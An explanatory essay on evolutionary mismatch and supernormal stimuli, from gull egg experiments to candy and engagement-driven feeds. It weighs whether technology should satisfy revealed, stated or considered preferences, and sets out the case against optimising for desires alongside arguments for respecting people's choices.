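# Evolutionary mismatch in human desires and what technology should optimise

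## How desires evolve and how they can miss their target

Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that once helped a species survive or reproduce becomes less helpful, or harmful, because the species' environment has changed. The standard human example is the taste for sweet things, which helped people who lived on wild food and seldom found much sugar, and which now helps sell soft drinks. Psychologists have applied the same idea to the desires for novelty, social information, sex and status, all of which modern products can stimulate.

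The idea matters for design because much technology now works by finding out what people want and supplying it. A recommender system, the software that selects and orders what someone sees in a feed or a shop, usually does this by predicting what the person will click on or watch. A chatbot does it by following requests, and its developers may also train it on users' ratings. If evolved desires often lead people towards the wrong things in modern surroundings, a system could satisfy those desires very well and still serve people badly. Some writers draw this conclusion, while others think the argument is flawed but disagree about where the flaw is.

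### Why desires aim at signals

No animal can perceive its own reproductive success when it has to act. It cannot tell by looking at a berry whether eating it will contribute to a surviving grandchild, and the outcome comes too late to guide the choice, but it can taste sweetness at once. So selection favoured animals that responded to things they could sense, provided that those things coincided often enough with food, safety or mates. The thing sensed is a proxy, a signal that stands in for something else.

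*Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes the human mind as holding many "if–then" rules, such as "if there is sweet-tasting food, eat it immediately." This was a good rule when food was scarce, sweetness indicated ripe fruit, and someone else would take any fruit left for tomorrow. People did not need to know why the rule worked, because the pleasure of eating was enough to keep them following it. The review treats the need for stimulation in the same way. People who found new things rewarding explored and learned, and people still find having nothing to do so unpleasant that participants in some studies preferred electric shocks.

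The desire for status fits the pattern too. According to the review, early humans lived in bands of roughly 100 to 150 people who mostly knew one another well, and they earned status largely through competence and generosity. High status brought allies, mates and deference, so someone who wanted it for its own sake would have gained these benefits without aiming for them.

The object of a desire is different from its evolutionary function. A child who wants a sweet wants the sweet itself, not calories or descendants. The sweet is a proxy, and its link to anything useful depends on the child's surroundings. A change in those surroundings can therefore break the link and leave the desire as strong as before.

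The surroundings in which the link held are usually called the ancestral environment. The term means the range of past conditions in which selection shaped a given trait. That range may differ from trait to trait, and it need not be a single place or period.

### How the link breaks

Li, Van Vugt and Colarelli (2018), in *The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis*, define mismatch as the lag that arises when the environment changes faster than an evolved mechanism can adapt. Humans have had little time to catch up. Yong and colleagues date the start of farming to about 12,000 years ago, industry to about 250 and information technology to about 50, and even the longest span is less than one per cent of human existence.

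The 2026 review sorts mismatches into three forms, and gives animal cases for each:

- *A cue changes in strength.* Modern surroundings may exaggerate it or dull it. Frogs in urban wetlands hear thinner choruses of their own species than frogs in natural ponds do, and the weaker signal impairs their breeding.
- *Something else replaces the cue.* Moths that steer by the moon fly to street lamps and get caught there.
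- *The behaviour is normal but its consequences have changed.* Migrating thrushes follow their evolved flight habits into panes of glass.

Li and colleagues suggest human examples of each. Being surrounded by many potential partners may disrupt the mechanism that sets people's commitment to their current partner. Internet pornography replaces a partner as a sexual cue, and people still choose tall, masculine leaders for jobs where height doesn't help. Li and colleagues also count the complete loss of a cue as a mismatch, such as the loss of the family network that once surrounded a new mother.

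Their other distinction matters more for design. In a "forced" mismatch, a new environment is imposed on the organism. A child's eyes may develop badly because the child spends the day looking at close, still objects, and the child's preferences have little to do with it. In a "hijacked" mismatch, the old and new stimuli are both available and the evolved mechanism favours the new one, as when a customer buys chocolate in a shop that also sells fruit. Li and colleagues explain this with the rule "prefer and eat the sweetest-tasting things". A person who follows that rule gets calories and vitamins when the sweet foods are fruit, yams and honey, but too many calories and few nutrients once soda and candy are available, even though nothing in the person has broken. Because hijacking works through choice, an observer who records only choices will see a customer getting what she prefers.

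Not all modern distress comes from evolutionary mismatch. Anxiety about a real threat, for example, is an evolved response working as it should. Anyone claiming a mismatch needs to explain what the mechanism evolved to do and how its inputs or consequences have changed. ProSocial World (2024) lists practical questions for testing such claims, and the issue of testing comes up again with the feeding trials.

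### Giant eggs and beer bottles

The clearest demonstrations of hijacking come from birds and fish. Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch zoologist and one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour, held that innate responses depend on only a few features of a situation. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) collects evidence for this. A male stickleback defending its territory attacked crude models with a red underside much more intensely than lifelike ones without the red. A robin attacked a bare tuft of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin whose breast was brown. Gulls tried to incubate objects of widely varying size and colour, so long as they were rounded.

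If a bird responds to a few features, an experimenter can exaggerate those features. Tinbergen and his students made plaster dummy eggs in different sizes, colours and markings and let nesting birds choose between these and real eggs. Most preferred dummies that were larger, more strongly coloured and more boldly marked than their own eggs. In the best-known case, from Tinbergen's book *The Study of Instinct* (1951), an oystercatcher could choose between an egg of its own kind, a herring gull's larger egg and a dummy about twice as long as the gull's. It mostly chose the dummy, which it could barely sit on. Such an object is called a supernormal stimulus because it triggers a response more strongly than the natural object for which the response evolved.

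Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends took the question much further by studying herring gulls with Rudolf Drent and others over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, as the French-language overview *L’univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)* recounts. *Baerends' eggs*, a page from the University of Groningen's museum, describes about two hundred fake eggs that he decorated with different patterns, as well as glass, square and giant eggs. The group offered gulls pairs of dummies and recorded which one a bird rolled back into the nest. The gulls were more likely to retrieve larger dummies, across models from half to twice the normal length. They preferred green backgrounds to brown ones, although brown is close to the most common colour of a real gull's egg, and many small dark speckles on a light background to a few large ones. The effects of size, shape, colour and speckling were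 roughly additive. When the researchers combined the most effective features in one dummy (one and a half times the size of a real egg, normally proportioned, green, densely and darkly speckled), the gulls clearly preferred it to real eggs.

The gulls' preference for bigger eggs had limits. They also showed a weaker preference for the normal size, which the researchers attributed to fear of the biggest dummies, and they responded less to odd shapes such as prisms and cylinders than to egg-shaped models. Still, the tests show that the egg that gulls most prefer is one no gull has ever laid. A plausible explanation is that herring gulls were under no strong pressure to recognise their eggs precisely. With no giant green eggs in the colony, a bird would have lost nothing by following a loose rule such as "the bigger the better", which is the same kind of rule as "the sweetest-tasting things".

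The classic results call for some caution. Tinbergen also ran famous tests of whether gull chicks peck at the red patch on a parent's bill. Carel ten Cate and colleagues repeated them in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009) and point out that his original counts showed more pecks at a black patch than at a red one. Those tests involved chicks, not eggs, but the discrepancy is a reason to rely on the long Groningen series rather than on textbook anecdote.

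The effect also occurs outside experiments. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that males of an Australian jewel beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown "stubbies" with small glass beads moulded into the surface. Yong and colleagues attribute the attraction to the bottle's colour, gloss, texture and size, which exaggerate features of the female. The bottle wasn't designed to attract beetles, yet the males preferred it to females. Sellers who compete for human customers, by contrast, can learn which signals attract them.

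### Fitness, pleasure and welfare

Biologists can call a beetle's attempt to mate with a bottle a failure because they measure fitness, which is success in leaving descendants. Few people judge their own lives that way. Welfare, or how well a person's life goes for that person, can move in the opposite direction from fitness. Li and colleagues consider a mismatch's effects on fitness and welfare separately, and give an example of each combination. Eating large amounts of processed sugar is bad for both. Contraception lowers fitness but gives people who do not want children what they want. Favouring a relative over a better-qualified candidate may raise fitness while it damages the business. Internet dating may benefit both for people with a lot to offer as partners. So showing that a desire has missed its evolutionary target does not show that anyone is worse off.

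Repeated choice is poor evidence that something is good for people's health, and it may also be weaker evidence of pleasure than it seems. Work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues suggests that being drawn to a thing and enjoying it are separate processes. They destroyed nearly all of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the reward circuits of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating, even with food beside them, and would have starved if they had not been fed by tube. But when the experimenters put a sugar solution into the rats' mouths, the animals made the same tongue movements that healthy rats make at a pleasant taste. In Berridge's terms, they still had "liking", the pleasure of having a thing, without "wanting", the pull towards it.

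The worrying case for a designer is the reverse, wanting without liking. The group produced this in other experiments, where rats worked harder for sweet food but showed no more pleasure when they got it. It is unclear how far the same split explains people's phone use, because the researchers had altered the rats' brains and measured pleasure by facial reactions to sugar. Still, behaviour is mainly evidence of wanting, and inferring liking from it requires an assumption.

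### Three kinds of preference

Suppose a woman picks up her phone in bed at eleven to look at the news and is still scrolling at half past midnight. What does she want?

Going by what she does, she wants more of the feed. This is her revealed preference, what a person is taken to want based on their choices or actions. Engagement, meaning observable use such as clicks, shares and time spent, is a record of revealed preference, and by that measure the night has gone well. If a friend messaged to ask what she wanted just then, she would say she wanted to sleep. This is her stated preference, and she might also give it in a survey, a rating or a request to a chatbot. Now suppose she thinks it over on a free morning, knowing how tired she is after such nights and how much she dislikes being the only one at work who has not heard the news. She concludes that she wants to read the news for ten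 minutes and then sleep. This is her considered preference, what a person would want after reflection with adequate information.

All three answers differ. A phone that did what she said she wanted would have locked itself at eleven and denied her the ten minutes of news she would want on reflection. Software can log what she does and ask her what she wants, but it has to estimate what she would conclude on reflection unless she has already reflected and reported the result. None of the three is her welfare by definition. Perhaps the news upsets her, and even ten minutes of it is a mistake. Some philosophers hold that a person's welfare consists in getting what she would want on reflection, but that is a theory about welfare and needs defending.

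### The argument, step by step

With these terms in hand, the case against building technology to satisfy desires runs as follows.

1. Natural selection gave people desires for proxies, such as sweetness, novelty and status, which in ancestral environments went along with survival and reproduction.
2. Modern products can supply those proxies, often more strongly than anything in ancestral environments did, without the things that the proxies used to go with.
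3. People often want and choose such products even when the products leave them worse off.
4. So a system built to satisfy revealed preferences will often serve people badly. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
5. Stated preferences come in part from the same desires, so a system built to satisfy them will often serve people badly too.
6. Designers ought to build technology that serves the welfare of the people who use it.
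7. So designers ought not to make the satisfaction of revealed or stated preferences the target of their systems. (From 4, 5 and 6.)

The animal experiments support premise 1 and make premise 2 easy to believe. They give much less support to premise 3, which concerns welfare rather than fitness, and contraception shows why the move from one to the other needs an argument. Premise 3 could support step 4 without any appeal to evolution. If people often choose what leaves them worse off, a system that caters to their choices will often serve them badly, wherever their desires came from. Premises 1 and 2 add an explanation, which gives some reason to expect the problem in new products before anyone has measured it.

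Premise 5 is weaker than it looks. The woman in bed says she wants to sleep, despite the pull of the feed. Both desires have evolved origins, but they may not share the same fault. Premise 6 is a moral claim. Someone who thinks designers should respect people's choices, whether or not those choices are good for them, will reject it even while accepting all the earlier premises. The conclusion only rules targets out, leaving open whether designers should aim at considered preferences, at welfare directly, or at something else.

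## The case that evolved desires mislead designers

When a gull sits on a plaster egg, its instinct fails to serve its evolved purpose, but that does not show that a person who eats a candy bar is worse off. The argument's most forceful proponents try to close this gap by asking who makes modern stimuli and what those makers gain from strengthening them.

### From plaster eggs to candy bars

In *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), Deirdre Barrett, an evolutionary psychologist at Harvard Medical School, starts from the premise that animals such as Tinbergen's birds meet supernormal stimuli mostly when an experimenter builds them, whereas people build their own. Her examples include sugary drinks, French fries, pornography, television, stuffed animals with huge eyes, speeches about menacing enemies, and even atomic bombs. The breadth of the list weakens it, since a sugary drink exaggerates a measurable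 feature of fruit, but it is much less clear what a bomb exaggerates.

Barrett's best case may be the teddy bear, which she describes in an essay for Rorotoko. Early teddies looked like bears, with a low forehead and a long snout. Over the following century manufacturers gave them larger foreheads and shorter snouts, like an infant's. Infants' own preferences don't seem to have driven this change. When researchers let children choose, four-year-olds took the adult-looking bear almost two and a half times as often as the baby-faced one, while children aged six to eight were three times as likely to take the baby-faced one. Barrett's explanation is that a very young child gains nothing by attaching to other babies, while adults and older children respond to infantile features by wanting to nurture. The toy had drifted towards the tastes of the people who bought it, and toymakers could bring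 this about without a theory of cuteness, simply by making more of whatever sold.

A cute bear leaves nobody worse off, but food that exploits evolved desires can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, used the candy bar as his main example in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007). The bar has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food in the ancestral environment. Because buyers can taste sugar but not health, the market rewards manufacturers far more for adding sugar than for making the bar healthier.

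### A shop with six foods

Suppose five natural foods have sweetness 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each food's nutritional value equals its sweetness. Someone who always takes the sweetest food available will also get the most nourishing one, whichever of the five are in season, and so will choose as well as a trained nutritionist would.

Now a factory adds a sixth food, with sweetness 9 and value 1. An eater following the same rule picks the factory food whenever it is available, and gets a value of 1, the lowest available, when they could have had 5. The eater hasn't changed, and sweetness still ranks the five natural foods perfectly. But the correlation between sweetness and value falls from exactly 1 across those five foods to exactly 0 across all six. A single product can have this large an effect because its sweetness is so far outside the old range.

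Next suppose that the shop installs software that measures what customers want by counting what they buy. Customers vary, but overall they buy in proportion to sweetness: of every 24 purchases, 9 are of the factory food, 5 are of the sweetest natural food, and so on down to 1 of the least sweet. Before the factory food arrived, the average value of a purchase was about 3.7. It is now about 2.7, the same as if customers chose at random. The software ranks the foods by sales and puts the factory food at the top of the page. If half the customers take the top item and the others choose as before, the average falls to about 1.8.

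The designer can't fix this with more customers or a better forecast, since the software may already predict purchases perfectly. An earlier test wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because sales were an excellent guide to nourishment when the shop sold only natural foods.

The example assumes that only food value matters, although a customer may reasonably care about taste for its own sake. It also assumes that customers cannot learn that the sweetest food leaves them hungry.

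### Whose interests desires serve

In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), Keith Stanovich, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, gives a more general reason to expect evolved desires to mislead designers. He borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's distinction between replicators and vehicles. Genes are replicators, which copy themselves, and human bodies are vehicles, which genes build and which carry the genes about. People exist because their ancestors were good vehicles, and Stanovich thinks that genes do not exist to serve people.

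A gene's "goal" is shorthand for whatever would have led to more copies of it. This goal usually coincides with the person's, because staying alive serves both. Where they conflict, Stanovich expects people's automatic responses to favour the genes, since selection shaped those responses by their effect on copying. In his account, an automatic response runs whenever its trigger appears, whether or not the person would approve. People can also reason more slowly. They can imagine an action without taking it, compare it with what they care about, and override the impulse. This override is the "rebellion" in his title. Many psychologists call the automatic processes System 1 and the deliberate ones System 2.

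The philosopher Sven Walter, reviewing *The Robot's Rebellion* in 2006, illustrates the idea with the taste for sweet and fatty food, which now works against people's desire for a healthy body and a long life. He also explains why Stanovich does not tell people simply to follow their own goals. A drug addict's goal, for example, is to keep taking drugs. Ideas too can spread because they are good at spreading, as Dawkins suggested when he coined the word "meme", and a person may hold a goal only for that reason. So Stanovich wants people to examine their desires, asking, for example, whether they want to want another piece of cake. If he is right, a designer who asks people what they want may still be misled, because advertising or fashion may have shaped the answer.

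Walter questions how the parts of the theory fit together. Stanovich uses errors such as misjudged probabilities and inconsistent preferences as evidence that automatic responses lead people astray. A conflict between genes and persons doesn't obviously explain these errors, because it is hard to see how they would help genes to spread. The theory explains appetites better, since it is easy to see how a liking for fat once helped genes to spread.

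Stanovich's later work puts more weight on surroundings. In *The Need for Rationality in a Hostile World* (2021), his Quillette review of a book by Steven Pinker, he calls an environment benign if it has cues that quick responses can use and nobody will exploit people for relying on them. An environment is hostile if the cues are missing or misleading, or if someone has arranged them for profit. He mentions the advertising industry, which he puts at $350 billion a year, and the extended warranty that a shop offers on a $150 device. In an interview, *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, he grants that the vast majority of automatic responses are highly rational. This large concession leaves the argument about design mostly intact, because quick responses may serve someone well all day and then fail in a shop whose owner profits from the failure.

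### Why selection would favour desires for food rather than descendants

No animal can see its reproductive success at the moment it acts, but people can reason about distant consequences. So why don't they just want descendants, and treat food as a means to that end? Part of the answer is that nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, as Yudkowsky points out in another post, *Thou Art Godshatter*. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) gives a more general answer with a mathematical model.

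In their model an agent makes one decision, such as whether to eat a food that is risky to get. "Success" means surviving long enough to reproduce. Eating leads to success with probability p and refusing leads to success with probability q. The agent doesn't know either probability and has only rough impressions of them. Success has a utility of 1, and the act of eating may carry an extra utility, y, whatever it leads to. Write Δ for the true advantage of eating, p − q, and δ for the agent's estimate of it. The agent eats if y + δ is greater than 0. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the value of y that produces the most successes satisfies

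E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0.

The taste for eating should be just strong enough that when the agent is undecided, eating and refusing really are equally good on average. An agent whose estimates are correct when it is undecided needs no taste for food and does best by caring only about the outcome. Other agents do better with a direct desire to eat, or with a direct aversion if they tend to overrate eating.

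In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, the chance of success from eating varies evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent perceives it exactly. The chance of success from refusing is always one third, but the agent's impression of it is pure noise. They calculate that the best y is one third. Extending their calculation gives a success rate of 50 per cent for an agent without the craving, about 52.5 per cent for an agent with it, and about 55.6 per cent for a perfectly informed agent. So the craving makes up for some of the agent's ignorance, though it also leads the agent to accept some foods it would do better to refuse.

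The strength of a desire is therefore a poor measure of the worth of its object, even in the environment where the desire evolved. In the model, the desire, y, corrects an error in the agent's judgement. An act of great value needs no special desire if the agent already understands its consequences, and desire should be strongest where the agent's judgement is least useful. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking, which people can put off for only a few seconds. People who have learned about nutrition still have cravings that suited ancestors who knew nothing about it.

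The model also helps to explain why desires depend on what is in view. Many people can happily leave cashews in the pantry but want to eat them once a bowl is on the table. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that ancestral people could judge the dangers of a particular hunt fairly well, but were much worse at judging whether it was safe to pass up food in front of them, since a famine might come next year. It was therefore useful for them to be open to reasons about the hunt but hard to dissuade from eating what was in front of them. On this account temptation had a use from the start, so it isn't simply a product of mismatch, and a person's inner conflict is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. But the account makes it harder to infer desires from choices, because a shop that moves the cashews changes what its customers want.

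A further problem is that satisfaction fades. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Luis Rayo and Gary Becker (2007) treat happiness as a measuring instrument with limited range and precision. Suppose it runs from 0 to 10 and people cannot feel a difference smaller than 1. If the scale had to cover every harvest from 0 to 1,000 handfuls of nuts, a gatherer could feel only differences of at least 100 handfuls. If it covers only the harvests she might reasonably expect, say 480 to 520, she can feel a difference of 4. But the scale then has to move with her expectations. Once she expects 520, and the scale runs from 500 to 540, a harvest of 520 feels like a 5 instead of a 10. She also judges what is achievable from her neighbours' harvests, so the scale moves with them too, and a good year can disappoint her if everyone else has had a better one.

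People do not seem to allow for this fading when they choose. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, cite psychologists' reports that people routinely overestimate how satisfying the results of a choice will be. They argue that selection may have favoured this error. If feelings adjust to past experience, an agent who foresees the adjustment may strike the wrong balance between present and future, and choosing on the basis of an inflated forecast reduces the problem. If they are right, both what people buy and what they say beforehand that they want would reflect inflated forecasts of satisfaction.

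These proofs show what selection could favour under certain assumptions, and nobody has measured y in a human brain. But they do establish that a well-adapted creature could have desires that mislead anyone who uses them to judge what is good for the creature.

### Why sellers go past the point of harm

Products become more appealing from year to year, unlike the beer bottle that attracted the beetles by accident. Yudkowsky suggests, using invented figures to illustrate the incentive, that a game company which makes its game 5 per cent more addictive may take half of a competitor's customers. The same incentive applies in the shop with six foods. If a second factory offers a food with sweetness 9.45 and every customer takes the sweetest food available, the first factory loses all its trade until it matches or beats that sweetness. A kinder owner who went back to sweetness 5 and value 5 would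 sell nothing, so the factories have a reason to keep making very sweet food even if no owner wishes the customers harm.

Yudkowsky considers a possible natural limit on how addictive games become. Players who lose their jobs can't pay their subscriptions, so a company might aim for a game that most people enjoy and only a few cannot stop playing. He doubts that this limit would hold while companies compete, and adds that candy makers did not stop when their products began to harm their customers. He also mentions at least three people who died after playing online games for days without rest. By his own account such deaths are exceptional, so they show how strong the pull can be for a few people but are weak evidence about the ordinary player.

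The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller (2015) argue more generally in *Phishing for Phools* that if firms in a competitive market can profit from a human weakness, sooner or later one will, for the same reason that shoppers soon fill the shortest checkout queue. One of their examples is Cinnabon, which sells an 880-calorie cinnamon roll and opens its shops where travellers will smell the baking. Akerlof and Shiller accept that markets are good at giving people what they choose, but object that markets do this just as efficiently when people choose badly.

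The argument doesn't apply equally to all products, because sellers compete on whatever buyers can detect. A baker who sells stale bread soon loses customers. Buyers find it much harder to trace heart disease to one food among many eaten over twenty years, or a bad month at work to an hour's lost sleep each night. The case for expecting harm is strongest where the harm is slow or has several causes.

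### Does the argument need willpower to run out?

If people could always resist temptation, none of this would matter much. But Yudkowsky argues that resisting it uses up "an exhaustible supply of mental energy". In 2007 many psychologists believed this. In a typical experiment, people who had just done a task that required self-control did worse on another such task than people whose first task had been easy. Earlier studies found an average effect of about 0.6 standard deviations.

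Large replications failed to confirm the ego-depletion effect. Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories and found an effect size of 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found an effect size of 0.06. People may still tire of resisting temptation over a long day, which a laboratory task of a few minutes cannot show. But there is now little reason to think that each refusal uses up a limited supply of willpower.

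Yudkowsky's argument requires only that people sometimes fail to resist temptation, and fail more often when it is stronger. It does not require willpower to run down with use. Suppose someone faces fifty temptations a day and refuses each one 98 per cent of the time, whatever the hour. She will give in about once a day. If a manufacturer makes the product more tempting and her refusal rate falls to 96 per cent, she will give in about twice.

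He thought that a superstimulus would deplete willpower faster than an ancestral temptation, and he wondered whether a shopfront advertising ice cream therefore harms even the people who walk past. The replications do remove that reason for thinking it harms them, but Samuelson and Swinkels supply another. In their model, going without cashews is worse when they are in sight, even though no willpower has been depleted.

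Barrett is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about self-control. She thinks willpower is a skill people can train, and that the most important step is to recognise a supernormal stimulus for what it is. She also favours changing the surroundings, for instance by taxing or even banning junk food. People can change their own surroundings too, by avoiding places that tempt them, and this is a large part of the case for respecting their choices. But a designer who counts purchases will still be misled, because the record will contain the one time the woman gave in and none of the forty-nine times she refused.

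### Feeds that learn from reactions

A candy maker has to guess what people will find tempting and then manufacture it, whereas a recommender system can find tempting posts by trial and error among millions that already exist. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) sets out a theory of the consequences. It defines functional misalignment as a systematic mismatch between what developers optimise a system to do, which is to predict observable behaviour, and the human goals that the predictions should serve. Lerman calls it functional because the system works exactly as designed.

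Her account begins with the data, where people's quick reactions are more frequent than their considered judgements and vary less from person to person. This makes them easier to predict, especially when people have too much to read. For example, most members of a group will react to an insult aimed at it, but whether they finish a long article about pensions depends on their age, their job, and how much time they have that evening. A model trained to predict clicks will predict responses to the insult more accurately, so it comes to favour such material without anyone deciding that it should.

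The predictions then alter the behaviour the system learns from, since users can click only on what they see. Suppose a feed starts with equal numbers of provoking and thoughtful posts, and users click on 10 per cent of the provoking posts and 5 per cent of the thoughtful ones. If the system divides each day's space in proportion to the previous day's clicks, provoking posts will outnumber thoughtful ones by 2 to 1 the next day, 4 to 1 the day after, and more than 1,000 to 1 after ten days, even though the users' tastes have not changed. Real systems have other rules that slow this down, but the example shows how a modest difference in reactions can greatly change what people see.

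When millions of people use such a system, Lerman expects effects that none of them chose. She cites the MusicLab experiment, in which participants listened to songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, and a song's popularity varied widely between otherwise identical settings. A song's quality, which the researchers measured separately in a control group, predicted its success poorly. She explains political hostility in a similar way. Feeds amplify anger at opponents, users notice that angry posts get attention, and they write more of them, so the supply of provoking material grows without a central producer.

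Lerman makes the connection to evolutionary mismatch most directly when she discusses body image. People tend to watch and copy those with high status, which was an efficient way to learn useful skills in the ancestral environment. A feed can now supply an endless series of idealised bodies. These provoke envy, which leads to engagement, and the system then shows more of them. She cites evidence that recommendation algorithms on short-video platforms show more extreme dieting content to users at risk of eating disorders.

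Some parts of the theory are better supported than others. Lerman reports no new data, and she acknowledges that researchers still disagree about whether social media causes poor mental health. MusicLab is good evidence for feedback, but it involved no personalised feed, and its result doesn't depend on any evolved appetite. Quick reactions also aren't necessarily bad ones. Stanovich counts well-practised skills among the automatic processes, so a doctor who stops at once on an important paper is reacting quickly too. Users may be happy with many of the things they click on without thinking, and only experiments on feeds can show how many.

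If Lerman is right, several popular remedies will fail. More behavioural data would add more of the same misleading signal, and a more accurate model might make matters worse. Telling users how the ranking works would not protect them from it either. She recommends surveys that ask people what they would prefer on reflection, along with limits on the feedback loops themselves. Setting those limits means deciding whose values a system should serve, which she regards as a moral decision as well as a technical one.

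## The case for respecting what people choose

Anyone who limits what a feed may show has to judge which of the things people click on leave them worse off. Defenders of choice think users should make that judgement themselves, for three independent reasons. People know things about their own lives that no designer knows. They have a right to make their own decisions, including bad ones. And anyone who tries to correct other people's desires has interests and evolved biases too.

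These reasons challenge different steps of the argument against satisfying desires. The appeal to knowledge is a reason to doubt that people often choose what leaves them worse off, or at least that an outsider can tell when they have. The appeal to rights is a reason to think that, even if people often do choose badly, designers need not put users' welfare ahead of their decisions. Doubts about the correctors concern what would happen if designers aimed at something other than what people want.

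### What an outsider can't see

In the shop with six foods, only nourishment mattered. In a real shop, the till records the same sale whether a customer buys the factory food for a child's birthday, after a twenty-mile run, or after promising himself he wouldn't.

Suppose the owner moves the food to a back shelf, and 20 of every 100 buyers are like the third man. If each of those 20 gains 3 units of welfare from the move and each of the other 80 loses 1, the move does harm overall. If each of the 20 gains 5 units, it does good overall. The sales figures are the same in both cases, so the owner can't tell from them whether the move does harm or good.

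*The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), a law-review article, raises this difficulty for planners in general. They would have to know how many people have a given bias and how strongly, and a single rule will restrict some people who have no problem while missing others who do. According to the article, people are also likely to regulate themselves less once somebody else does it for them. A customer who used to avoid the candy aisle might start walking down it because the shop has promised to keep it healthy.

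People know their own lives, but an outsider often knows more about the chemistry of food. The outsider can still give them the facts and let them decide. An article from the Cato Institute on paternalism and psychology argues that people make fewer errors when they have a reason to avoid them. In one experiment, subjects predicted more accurately when they earned five cents for each right answer. But the article also expects more errors where suppliers earn more by changing people's opinions. Makers of candy and games are often in that position.

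### Can heavy use be reasonable?

Becker and Murphy (1988) argue in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* that even strong addictions, which look like the clearest cases of people choosing badly, are usually rational. By this they mean that the addict follows a consistent plan that takes the future into account.

In their model, a person's satisfaction at any moment depends on how much of the addictive good she is using, c, on her other spending, and on a stock, S, which represents the lasting effects of her past use. The stock follows the rule

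change in S = c − fS,

where f is the share of the stock that fades in each period. A larger stock makes further use more rewarding. If the good is harmful, a larger stock also lowers her satisfaction or her earnings, and she counts this future damage as part of the price of using more today. She is potentially addicted if using more now leads her to use more later, which happens when the reward from further use grows faster than its full price.

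Some invented figures show how a habit can keep growing. Suppose a tenth of a smoker's stock fades each year. At a stock of 1,000 packs, her best plan is to smoke 100 packs a year, which replaces what fades. At 1,200, her best plan is 130 packs, but only 120 fade, so the habit grows. At 800, her best plan is 70 packs, but 80 fade, so she gradually gives up. Two people with the same tastes can therefore end up as a heavy smoker and a non-smoker because one of them went through a divorce or a war. The model also explains why people often end strong addictions abruptly. If a smoker expects to smoke very little in future, smoking today is worth much less to her, so she does best to stop at once.

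On this account, heavy use shows that a person prefers continuing to stopping, given her past use, but not that she is happy. Becker and Murphy reply to critics that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be unhappier if someone took the good away. They compare a smoker who wants to stop but can't with a single person who wants to marry but can't, and argue that both will act once they find a way whose benefits sufficiently outweigh its drawbacks.

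Smokers seem to look ahead. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per head in the United States had fallen by 34 per cent eleven years after the Surgeon General's first report on smoking, in 1964. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Gruber and Koszegi (2000) found that monthly cigarette consumption dropped after American states had passed tax increases but before the increases took effect, as Becker and Murphy's model predicts.

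But Gruber and Koszegi then changed one assumption and supposed that a smoker's preferences are inconsistent over time. What she plans today for next month is not what she will want then. This version also predicts the early drop, so the best evidence that smokers plan ahead can't show that their plans are consistent. But its consequences for policy are very different, because smokers now harm their own future selves. Gruber and Koszegi estimate that the best tax would be at least a dollar a pack higher than in Becker and Murphy's version.

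Becker and Murphy's standard of rationality is also easy to meet. They acknowledge that even someone who ignores the future completely can satisfy it. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more shortsightedly than older and better educated ones. Even if a careless teenager's smoking is rational in this sense, that is little evidence that it is good for him.

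In the model, the same amount of a harmful good gives less satisfaction as past use accumulates. So a person can use more every year and enjoy life less every year, even though she makes the best choice available to her each time. That is a reason not to take the good away by force, but it doesn't give designers a reason to treat rising use as a sign of success.

### No inner chooser to uncover

Many economists who accept that people make mistakes propose to work out what someone would have chosen without those mistakes, and to aim for that. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this "preference purification". Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On this view, the agent's consistent preferences should appear once the shell's distortions are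 removed. They object that the economists assume this inner agent is rational without describing how it thinks.

One of their examples is a well-known experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation was $3.12. Others first received the mug and then said whether they would sell it for the same sums, and their median valuation was $7.12. Students in both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so the difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low.

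Another experiment offered workers a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks such as Mars bars more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Hunger may make people overrate a Mars bar, but a full stomach may also make them underrate it, so we can't assume that the after-lunch choice is closer to what they really want.

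Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. If energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, a customer who pays more than she needed to has made a mistake, because hardly anyone would dispute that paying less for the same thing is better. Apples and Mars bars can't be ranked this way unless health is the only thing that matters about a snack. Asking people how happy they are doesn't provide a ranking either, because their answers depend partly on what they happen to be thinking about.

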